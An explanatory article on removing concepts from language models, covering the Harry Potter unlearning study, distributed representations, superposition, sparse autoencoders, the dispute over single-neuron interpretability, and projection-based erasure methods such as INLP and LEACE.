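# Distributed concepts in language models and the knowledge that leaks back after a concept is removed

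## What it means to remove a concept from a language model

Concept removal techniques aim to make a trained language model lose one piece of its knowledge and keep the rest. Developers want to remove copyrighted books, personal data, and false or dangerous material this way because retraining a large model is too expensive. A concept here is a thing, person, topic or relation about which a model has connected knowledge, such as Harry Potter or "capital city". Unlearning changes a trained model, usually by training it further, so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. Ablation deletes or replaces part of a model's activity or weights, often just to see what depends on that part. Erasure is a kind of ablation that aims to make one concept unreadable or unusable and leave everything else intact.

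In the best-known attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Meta's chat model Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. The removal took about one GPU-hour (an hour of work by one graphics processor), compared with more than 184,000 for the original training. Afterwards the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". But it still put Hogwarts first when asked to list famous fictional schools.

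The leftover Hogwarts is a small example of a general problem. A model stores a concept in many places, and it also uses those places for related concepts.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model has a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 2 7B, and each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

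Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, so that the state at the last word of "Harry Potter's two best friends are" can take in the name at the start. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the running state when it fires, and the output of the whole MLP is the sum

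$$\mathbf{o} = \sum_j m_j \mathbf{v}_j$$

where $m_j$ is how strongly neuron $j$ fires and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is its fixed vector. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, count 11,008 neurons per layer in Llama 2 7B, or 352,256 in all. The vectors $\mathbf{v}_j$ belong to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that then stay put. The strengths $m_j$ and the residual stream are activations, or states. They exist only while the model is processing some text.

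A representation is the pattern of activity or weights by which a model encodes a concept. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which researchers can read or change the presence of a concept. To find representations, researchers can train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a concept from the model's states. They can also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few units from a large set. These units are called features, and one might be active mainly on text about wizards.

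### Local and distributed representation

How hard removal is depends on how a network stores its knowledge. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, set out the two basic schemes. In a local representation each entity has one computing element to itself. In a distributed representation a pattern of activity over many elements stands for the entity, and each element takes part in representing many entities. The stock example of the local scheme is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that the field has largely abandoned this picture for the distributed one. (Superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, is one account of the sharing.)

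If Llama had a grandmother cell for Harry Potter, a single unit that represented only that concept, removing it would be trivial. In a distributed representation, similar concepts share units, so changing one tends to change the others. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. The network stores this fact by adjusting the connections from the units that represent chimpanzees. Many of those units also represent gorillas, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. This is useful in ordinary learning because it is how the network generalizes. But removing a concept also changes connections, and there is no obvious reason why removing knowledge about chimpanzees would leave knowledge about gorillas intact.

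To study the effects of damage, Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to 20 randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. Each middle unit helped to represent many words. After long training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words but did not erase any word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word. They compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows some brain injuries, in which a person who sees PEACH may say APRICOT. Likewise, when a damaged language model gives a fluent, specific but wrong answer, the damage itself can be the cause.

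Graceful degradation is the gradual decline in a network's performance as parts of it fail. A conventional program would break instead. Early researchers demonstrated this by disabling units at random. Millière and Buckner cite, among other work, research on NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English text into speech. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* describes the network's memories for pronunciation as shared among many processing units. Graceful degradation helps a network survive accidental damage, but it also makes a concept hard to remove. Cutting a few units leaves most of the concept intact, and cutting enough to remove it impairs everything else those units do.

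In the same experiments, Hinton and his co-authors added noise to every connection of the middle layer, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained the network on most of the words, errors on the omitted words also fell substantially. The pairings were all random, so the retrained words gave no information about the omitted ones. But all the words shared the same weights, so repairing the weights for some words partly repaired them for the others. This was a toy network with twenty words, much simpler than Llama 2, and random noise is cruder than a removal aimed at one concept. Still, the experiment shows one way lost knowledge can return without anyone teaching it again.

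### Where Harry Potter ends

Researchers have to decide what knowledge to remove along with Harry Potter before they can test whether a model has lost the concept. Hermione Granger exists only inside the story, so it is hard to see how a model could lose Harry and keep her. But J. K. Rowling is a real person with a biography and news coverage, and boarding-school fantasy is a genre that includes many books unrelated to her.

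Eldan and Russinovich define their target as a set of texts. If $X$ is all the training data and $Y$ is the part to forget, the aim is to imitate a model trained only on the rest, $X \setminus Y$. Such a model would have been trained on reviews, film coverage and encyclopedia articles but not the novels, so it could presumably still identify Hermione and Rowling. In practice, they targeted more than the novels, adding about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries to the 2.1 million tokens of the books. They also say that the model should forget the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts", not the name itself.

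Hong and colleagues instead define removal in terms of the concept. They say that after a successful removal, the model should be unable to generate information about Harry Potter, such as who his two best friends are or that Rowling created him. Under this definition, it makes no difference whether a fact came from the novels or from a newspaper.

It is harder to say whether the genre of the Harry Potter books is part of the concept to be removed. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 terms from the books with generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They then trained the model towards the continuations it would give for the rewritten text. These substitutes kept the genre, since the text still described a school for wizards. But when they scored the model's familiarity with the books, they counted an unprompted mention of a wizard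 as a sign of it, with a fifth of the weight of a name found only in the books.

A concept's scope can reasonably be defined in several ways, but the choice determines what counts as successful removal. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists answers from the model that unlearned Harry Potter. One answer is that Rowling did not write the series, and another, to a different question, is that no book series called "Harry Potter" exists. If the goal was to remove the whole concept, these answers at least withhold the fact. Compared with the answers of a model that was simply never trained on the novels, they are false statements introduced by the removal.

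### Three claims in one phrase

Even after we decide what a concept includes, "the concept is gone" can be a claim about the model's answers, its internal states or its weights. In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false, and much confusion comes from treating proof of one as proof of another.

Removing a concept can mean that the model no longer mentions it in its answers. Eldan and Russinovich tested this for Harry Potter with 300 prompts, and the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 over 120 steps of training. Over the same steps, the probability that "magic" would follow "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero. These effects are large, but they were shown only for the prompts tested. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged this and released the model so that others could attack it. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes the removal as "harder than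 reported" in its subtitle. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model that had seemingly unlearned Harry Potter, when asked about him in Russian, replied in Russian that he is a fictional character from the novels of the English writer Joan Rowling.

A guardrail, which is an instruction or filter placed around a model, can also stop the model from saying something without removing any knowledge, because the weights stay the same. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), a Llama 2 chat model with a guardrail is asked about the device that let Hermione travel back in time. It replies that it has never heard of such a thing, and addresses the user as Hermione. The paper counts this as correct unlearning, which is fair if unlearning is judged only by the model's answers.

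The claim about states is that nobody can read the concept from the model's activations any more. A model's states can still carry a concept that the model won't discuss. For example, a model that declines questions about Harry Potter has to recognize them first, so its states must carry the concept. Researchers test the claim with probes, but a probe may find information that plays no part in the model's answers. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence, since most probes are linear and could miss a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly.

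The strongest claim is that a concept has been removed from the weights, which means that no input will make the model produce it again because the means of producing it are gone. The distinction between states and weights is old. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, a companion chapter to the one on distributed representations, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton stress that their networks store the connection strengths needed to recreate patterns, not the patterns themselves. So if a researcher removes a concept from the residual stream while the model runs, the weights will produce it again once the removal stops.

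Further training changes a model's weights, but perhaps not the ones that store the concept. Hong and colleagues searched for neurons whose fixed vectors promote the vocabulary of a single concept. One in Llama 2 raises the scores of tokens such as "Harry", "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "Platform". They then applied six unlearning methods based on fine-tuning to a range of concepts and compared each vector's top words before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap in Llama 2 stayed between 0.980 and 0.988, even though the model's answers changed a great deal. They acknowledge that these methods may have altered other relevant weights that they did not examine. When they instead damaged the concept's vector directly, the overlap fell to 0.022, but the model's answers still kept a fair part of their old wording. They suggest that other parameters probably encode the concept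 too, as one would expect if its representation is distributed.

No finite set of tests can establish that a concept is gone from a model's weights. Even if it is gone, a user can bring it back into the model's internal states through the prompt, for example by typing out the plot of Harry Potter.

### Leakage, bridging and collateral damage

Leakage is information about a removed concept that someone can still read from the model's states or answers. Eldan and Russinovich used the word "leaks" for a few of their model's answers. In one, the model listed a "Hogwarts School for Magic" but credited it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, so it had kept the name but lost the connection to Harry Potter. When asked for the wizarding world's insult for people of non-magical parentage, it answered "Mudblood", as it had before the removal. They note that none of the leaks they found went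 beyond what is on Wikipedia. They suspect the leaks came from material outside the books, such as text about merchandise or the theme park, which their removal did not cover.

Bridging is leakage in which the model reaches the removed content through neighbouring concepts or facts. Suppose a removal deletes the answer to "Who are Harry's best friends?" but leaves the fact that Hermione's best friends are Harry and Ron. The model could then infer the answer in one step. Bridging has no settled technical name. The nearest established term is "bridge entity", which research on multi-step questions uses for the intermediate item that links the question to its answer. In "Where was the author of Harry Potter born?", the bridge entity is J. K. Rowling.

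Neighbouring concepts can also supply a missing fact without a chain of other facts leading to it. McClelland and colleagues built a small network that stored the age, education, marital status and occupation of each member of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. They left out the fact that Lance was a burglar, then queried the network about him. His remaining properties partly activated the men who resembled him. Those men were all burglars, so they activated that occupation for Lance too. (Each man had his own unit in this network, so bridging does not require a fully distributed representation.) The answer was correct, but McClelland and colleagues note that this was not guaranteed. If Lance had been the one bookie among similar burglars, the network would have given the same answer.

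Leakage is hard to judge because a right answer after a removal may be a surviving memory or a good guess from similar cases. Hinton and his co-authors argued that networks with distributed concepts have no sharp line between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction. If they are right, a correct answer alone cannot show whether the model remembered the fact or reconstructed it.

Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge that the removal was meant to keep. The crudest way to unlearn a text, training the model to avoid each of its words, easily causes it. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a passage in which Harry says "Hello. My name is" and then his name. Penalizing the model for predicting the name would make it begin to forget the phrase "my name is" more than anything about wizards. Their own method avoids this, and its scores on general benchmarks barely changed; the score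 on one set of hard science questions fell from 0.440 to 0.414. But such benchmarks measure broad ability, so the scores would hardly change even if the model lost everything it knew about Rowling or about other school stories. If the removed concept has a distributed representation, the damage would fall on related topics like these.

Eldan and Russinovich warn that their method may remove more than its target, such as what the model knew from the Wikipedia article on the books. They assume that a little fine-tuning on related material would easily restore this knowledge. But in the 1986 experiment, retraining the network on some words brought back others left out of the retraining, so a model that relearns the Wikipedia article might also recover some of what it knew of the novels.

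## How a concept is spread across a model

When Hong and colleagues damaged a concept's vector in Llama 2, some knowledge of the concept survived, probably because it was also stored in other neurons in the same layer or in other layers. A concept can also lie along a direction that involves many neurons and overlaps with the directions of other concepts, so no short list of neurons identifies it. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to handle these overlapping directions, but SAEs also split concepts across multiple features.

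### Superposition and interference

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, although early interpretability researchers hoped that each would stand for one concept. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network, and trained a sparse autoencoder to find better units.

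Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example of how neurons could share concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. If someone deletes neuron 1, cat and chair each lose half their signal and bread is unaffected. Neuron 2 still fires for cats and neuron 3 for chairs, so neither concept is gone. With three neurons, this code represents only three concepts, the same number as giving each concept its own neuron, but tens of thousands of neurons have enough combinations for millions of concepts.

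Superposition is the same idea in terms of directions. Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of concept $i$, and let $a_i$ be how strongly that concept is present. The model's state is then $\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{d}_j$, and measuring the state along $\mathbf{d}_i$ gives

$$\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

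The first term is the concept itself. The sum is interference from every other concept whose direction overlaps with it. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, which would not interfere at all, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions can represent more concepts, but with small errors. The errors are tolerable because most concepts are absent from any given passage, as diesel engines usually are from text about Quidditch, so most of the $a_j$ are zero.

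The errors grow when there are few dimensions or when several overlapping concepts occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that together represent five concepts. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, the neurons' combined activity may match the pattern for "apple".

Overlap also determines how much deleting one concept's direction damages other concepts. The simplest deletion subtracts the part of the state that lies along $\mathbf{d}_i$, which removes everything concept $i$ contributed. If a different concept $j$ is present on its own, the same subtraction removes a share $(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)^2$ of its signal. That share is 1% for an overlap of 0.1 and 36% for an overlap of 0.6. If concepts had random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all overlaps would be tiny, and deleting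 one concept would barely affect the others.

Related concepts don't have random directions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* mentions networks in which the seven days of the week lie in a single plane, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. Suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle and a researcher deletes the direction for Tuesday. Monday and Wednesday each lose 39% of their signal. Friday and Saturday, which point almost the opposite way from Tuesday, each lose 81%. The deletion reduces the plane to a line, on which the other six days still have six different positions and Tuesday is at zero. In a sentence that has to name some day, a reading of zero would identify Tuesday. Representations in a real model are less tidy than a perfect circle, but the example shows two problems with deleting a concept. The deletion weakens related concepts,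 and their arrangement still carries information about the missing one.

### The same concept in several layers

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the final state at a token is a sum:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{x}_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( \mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{o}_\ell \right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is what the attention heads of layer $\ell$ add, and $\mathbf{o}_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Neurons in layer 10 and in layer 25 can both add information about Harry Potter. It matters whether they add it along the same direction, because if every layer encoded concepts differently, a direction that a researcher found in one layer would be useless in another.

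Several earlier studies suggested that representations change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. (Shone did the work as an Anthropic Fellow and Dunlap is at Anthropic.) They report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

A researcher who knows the vector for a concept can search most of the model for neurons that add it. But if the researcher deletes that direction from the state only at layer 10, any neuron at layer 25 that also encodes the concept can add the direction back, and the remaining layers can then use it.

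### One concept, many features

An SAE is supposed to give each concept its own feature. Researchers usually check this one concept at a time. For example, they find a feature for positive sentiment and show that it is active on positive text. This doesn't show whether other features also encode positive sentiment, or whether changing the feature affects anything else. To find out, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several concepts together in *From Isolation to Entanglement*.

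They used a grammar to generate sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. Controlling the generator also let them make two properties, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often than chance. They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained SAEs of several designs on the models' activations. For comparison, they used linear probes, as well as SAEs that other researchers had trained on much larger collections of natural text.

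Two of their measures are especially useful here. Both start from a table $R$, in which the entry $R_{ij}$ is the importance of feature $i$ for predicting concept $j$:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij} \qquad\qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log R_{ij}$$

Disentanglement, $D_i$, measures whether a feature helps to predict one concept or many. It is near 1 if the feature is informative about a single concept. Completeness, $C_j$, measures whether a concept is predicted by one feature or many. It is near 1 only if one feature accounts for nearly all of the predictive power.

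All the SAEs had high disentanglement (a typical feature was sensitive to one concept) and low completeness (a typical concept was spread over many features). Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features, and the probes generally stopped improving at about 10. So a researcher who deletes the single best feature for past tense would leave around nine others from which a probe could still recover part of the concept. This makes removal harder but doesn't seem to make it impossible, since one could in principle find and delete all ten.

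The steering experiment is more worrying. Steering means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs and watching what changes. Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Because the features had looked so clean, they expected that steering might fail to change the target concept but would not change other concepts much.

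Steering did raise the target concept as intended, but it moved unrelated concepts as well. The authors define the selectivity of a feature as the size of its effect on its own concept divided by the summed size of its effects on all unrelated ones:

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in the log-odds of concept value $j$ when they steer the feature for $i$, and $j$ skips the other values of the same concept. (If the target is "news", the fall in "science" doesn't count against the feature.) Average selectivity ranged from 0.25, for one SAE on Gemma, to 0.84, for another on Pythia. A score of 0.25 means that the unrelated effects together were four times the size of the intended one. That total covers seven to nine unrelated values, so each moved roughly half as much as the target. Some individual features did much better, with a best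 score of 1.29.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the features interact by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. So each feature affects several concepts independently of the other features, and the effects add up. Drawing on earlier work by Arad and colleagues, they suggest this may be because the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. A researcher who picks features by what activates them may therefore be picking the wrong ones to steer.

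This applies only partly to removing Harry Potter. The models are tiny by current standards, the sentences are artificial, and nearly every sentence has tense and voice, whereas most text has nothing to do with Harry Potter. Steering to five times the maximum is also a stronger intervention than setting a feature to zero, so an ablation could have much smaller side effects. Still, clean-looking features don't guarantee an intervention without side effects, and only measuring the other concepts would have revealed the problem.

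### The dispute over single neurons

SAEs are worth this trouble only if neurons are too tangled to use directly, and in 2026 several groups began to doubt that they are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons with SAE features as units for tracing circuits, the sets of components that cause a particular output. They found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, so explaining the model's behaviour in terms of neurons takes no more parts. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features disentangled concepts better than a model's original activations did, but this doesn't quite conflict with the newer result, because they tested the coordinates of a layer's activation vector and Arora and colleagues tested the neurons inside the MLP.

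*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the examples that convinced the field. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had himself helped to establish the idea of polysemantic neurons. In many current models, a neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and these two signs, called poles, can mean different things. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

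Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. In his account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things. Recursive generalization groups things because they are related, rather than because they rarely occur together, as superposition would.

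IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* also summarizes Cammarata's new reading of the cat-and-car neuron: cat faces and car fronts share a pointed V shape, and the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he counts 99–100% of those in the improved versions as easily interpretable. He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions were coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each. They did not combine unrelated things, which superposition would suggest they should.

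Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions, writing that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". For instance, one neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* but weakly on other voyages and the steam engines of the period.

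In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI rated 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but those neurons belonged to an older model, GPT-2 XL. The headline change from 1.7% to 90% is therefore not a like-for-like improvement, as the newsletter thezvi warns. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This is still a very large change, but he used different tools the second time and judged what counts as one meaning himself.

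Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence because it tests what neurons do as well as what activates them. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP units for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those units each time the model ran, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations, where its role is easiest to describe. They also grouped each neuron's activity by the other components it works with, and found that most neurons have either a single role or one dominant role. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

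These results answer only part of Nanda's objection. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes. An average loss over all kinds of text is also a poor measure of rare knowledge. A fact that comes up once in a million passages could depend entirely on weak activations, and losing it would barely change the 2.9%. Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since it may have a different role in combination with another neuron. This is a more serious problem for someone deleting the neuron than for someone interpreting the model, because deletion removes every role, including any that nobody has found.

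### Readable neurons and distributed facts

Even if Cammarata is right that almost every neuron has one main job, removing a concept may take more than finding its neuron and deleting it. A neuron is readable when it does few things, but many readable neurons can contribute to the same fact, which makes that fact distributed. Mueller and colleagues found this combination in SAE features, where disentanglement was high and completeness low.

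Shone and Dunlap studied how facts are spread across neurons. They examined the text that makes each neuron fire and the vector it adds to the residual stream, and switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could follow how the model recalled it. Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several interpretable paths. As a hypothetical example, a question about who wrote the Harry Potter books might activate a neuron for British novelists, another for fantasy series and a third for Rowling herself, all of which make "Rowling" more likely.

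A toy calculation shows why deleting one neuron rarely matters when a concept is spread across many. Suppose ten neurons each add one point to the score of the right answer, which leads its nearest rival by six. Deleting any one of them leaves a lead of five, and the model answers wrongly only once seven are gone. A good deal of the evidence for the right answer may therefore remain even when the model answers wrongly. The other three neurons still raise the right answer's score, so a small boost from the prompt or from further training could bring that answer back.

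The neurons also contribute to more than one fact. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output is simple, but it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description based on those inputs doesn't mention "John". A researcher who deleted the neuron to remove knowledge of password cracking would also remove some of the model's support for a fact about the Bible.

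Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that a neuron is not an arbitrary bundle of concepts, but it doesn't measure the collateral damage from removing one. The "John" neuron adds only one thing on each occasion, yet removing it would still damage two unrelated facts. Inc. Russia, reporting on the companion study of unlearning, likewise says that the neurons that hold a fact also help process other information, so complete removal may harm useful abilities.

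### What the views predict for ablation

If superposition is the main reason concepts share neurons, the damage from deleting a neuron should be hard to predict. Deleting one that responds to Harry Potter might impair the model's knowledge of tax law, for example, because the two topics rarely occur together and so could share a neuron with little interference. The best remedy would be to find the concept's direction with an SAE or a probe and delete that instead. This would do little harm to most other concepts and more to the few whose directions overlap heavily with the deleted one.

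Recursive generalization predicts that deleting a neuron will damage only related concepts. Deleting the *Titanic* neuron should make the model worse at steamships and sea voyages but not at tax law. If small networks have one neuron for many kinds of car, deleting neurons can't remove one kind without hurting the others. Larger networks, with narrower neurons, should allow more precise removal. Cammarata's evidence for this comes mainly from image networks that he trained himself, so it is unclear how far it holds for facts in a language model.

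Shone and Dunlap's findings suggest that deleting a single neuron usually has no visible effect on a model's recall of a fact. Removing the fact would require deleting a set of related neurons, and this would most threaten other facts that use many of the same neurons. The most closely related facts should be easy to guess, such as those about other British novelists when the target is Rowling. Cases like "John" are harder to guess, because two facts can share a neuron merely by sharing a word in their answers.

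These predictions are all about which concepts lie near each other, and Mueller and colleagues give a reason not to trust them too far. Sentiment and tense have no obvious connection, and their features looked separate on every measure taken before the intervention, but steering still changed concepts it should have left alone. A researcher who removes Harry Potter from a model therefore has to check for damage to knowledge of Rowling and other school stories, and also to some subjects that seem unrelated.

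## Methods of removal and what each leaves behind

Researchers can remove a concept by changing a model's activations while it runs or by changing its weights permanently. Most of the theory concerns activations, where small examples show exactly what a removal misses.

The simplest methods replace the activity of chosen neurons or features. Suppose a neuron usually fires at about 2, but at 5 on text about Harry Potter. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is below its usual value. Later layers then receive a state unlike those in training, so the model may go wrong for reasons unrelated to Harry Potter. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average of about 2, which is a more natural value. Resample ablation uses the neuron's value on another text, picked at random. That value is natural, but it brings in whatever the neuron represented in the other text, so researchers usually average results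 over many draws. None of these methods directly changes the other units that encode the concept.

### Deleting directions

Projection removes a direction instead of a unit, by the same subtraction that would delete Tuesday from the circle of weekdays. For a state $\mathbf{h}$ and a concept direction $\mathbf{c}$ of length 1, the edited state is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{c}$$

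If $\mathbf{h} = (3, 2, 1)$ and the concept direction is $\mathbf{c} = (1, 0, 0)$, projecting out $\mathbf{c}$ gives $(0, 2, 1)$, so the first axis no longer carries the concept. But if the model also encodes the concept along the second axis, it can still be read from the 2 that remains there. The projection also damages the neighbouring concept $\mathbf{n} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which becomes $(0, 0.8, 0)$ and loses 36% of its squared length.

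An obvious remedy is to repeat the removal, as *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects every state so that its component along the classifier's direction is zero, and trains a new classifier on the projected states. It repeats this until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. In the example above, two rounds could remove both axes and leave $(0, 0, 1)$. The same two rounds would reduce the neighbour to $(0, 0, 0)$.

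Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to try to remove gender from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. Their data was 7,500 words that lean male, 7,500 that lean female and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the removal, a linear classifier told the male words from the female words every time. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, about what guessing would give. But a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still got 85.0%. The researchers had expected this, since INLP only targets what a linear classifier can use.

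They also concluded that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions. However, the number of rounds is not a count of the places where a model keeps a concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the line between the average male vector and the average female vector, prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less, though INLP did better on one test of biased word associations. A classifier's direction depends on how the two groups are spread out as well as on where their averages lie, so removing that direction can leave some of the difference between the averages, which the next classifier can detect.

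Adversarial erasure, or RLACE, looks for the best cut directly. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) sets up a contest between a projection $P$, which removes a chosen number of dimensions, and a linear classifier with weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the contest as

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\theta}} \max_{P} \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\ \boldsymbol{\theta}^\top P \mathbf{x}_n\right)$$

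where $\mathbf{x}_n$ is a state, $y_n$ says whether the concept is present, and $\ell$ is the classifier's error. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the projection to defeat it. Exact projections are awkward to optimize because a blend of two projections is usually not a projection. The method therefore allows blends during training and converts the result to a true projection at the end. Because the opponent is linear, the projection has no reason to remove anything that only a non-linear classifier could use.

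### What a linear guarantee covers

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept, in a sense defined below, if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the concept. With two groups, such as texts that mention Harry Potter and texts that don't, an eraser only has to remove the difference between two averages, which lies along a single direction.

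The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), does this with a formula and needs no repeated training:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - W^{+} P\, W \left(\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[X]\right)$$

The formula first subtracts the average state $\mathbb{E}[X]$. The matrix $W$ then "whitens" the result, rescaling it so that the states vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. $P$ picks out the part correlated with the concept, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts that part from the original state. Much as in mean ablation, this sets the deleted part to its average rather than zero. The edit changes the states less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that equalizes the group averages.

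The proof that equal averages are enough starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score on a group equals its score on the group's average state. For convex error measures, which include the ones normally used in training, the classifier's average error therefore can't be lower than it would be if every state were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are all the same, that replacement would give the classifier the same input every time, so it can do no better than a classifier that ignores the state.

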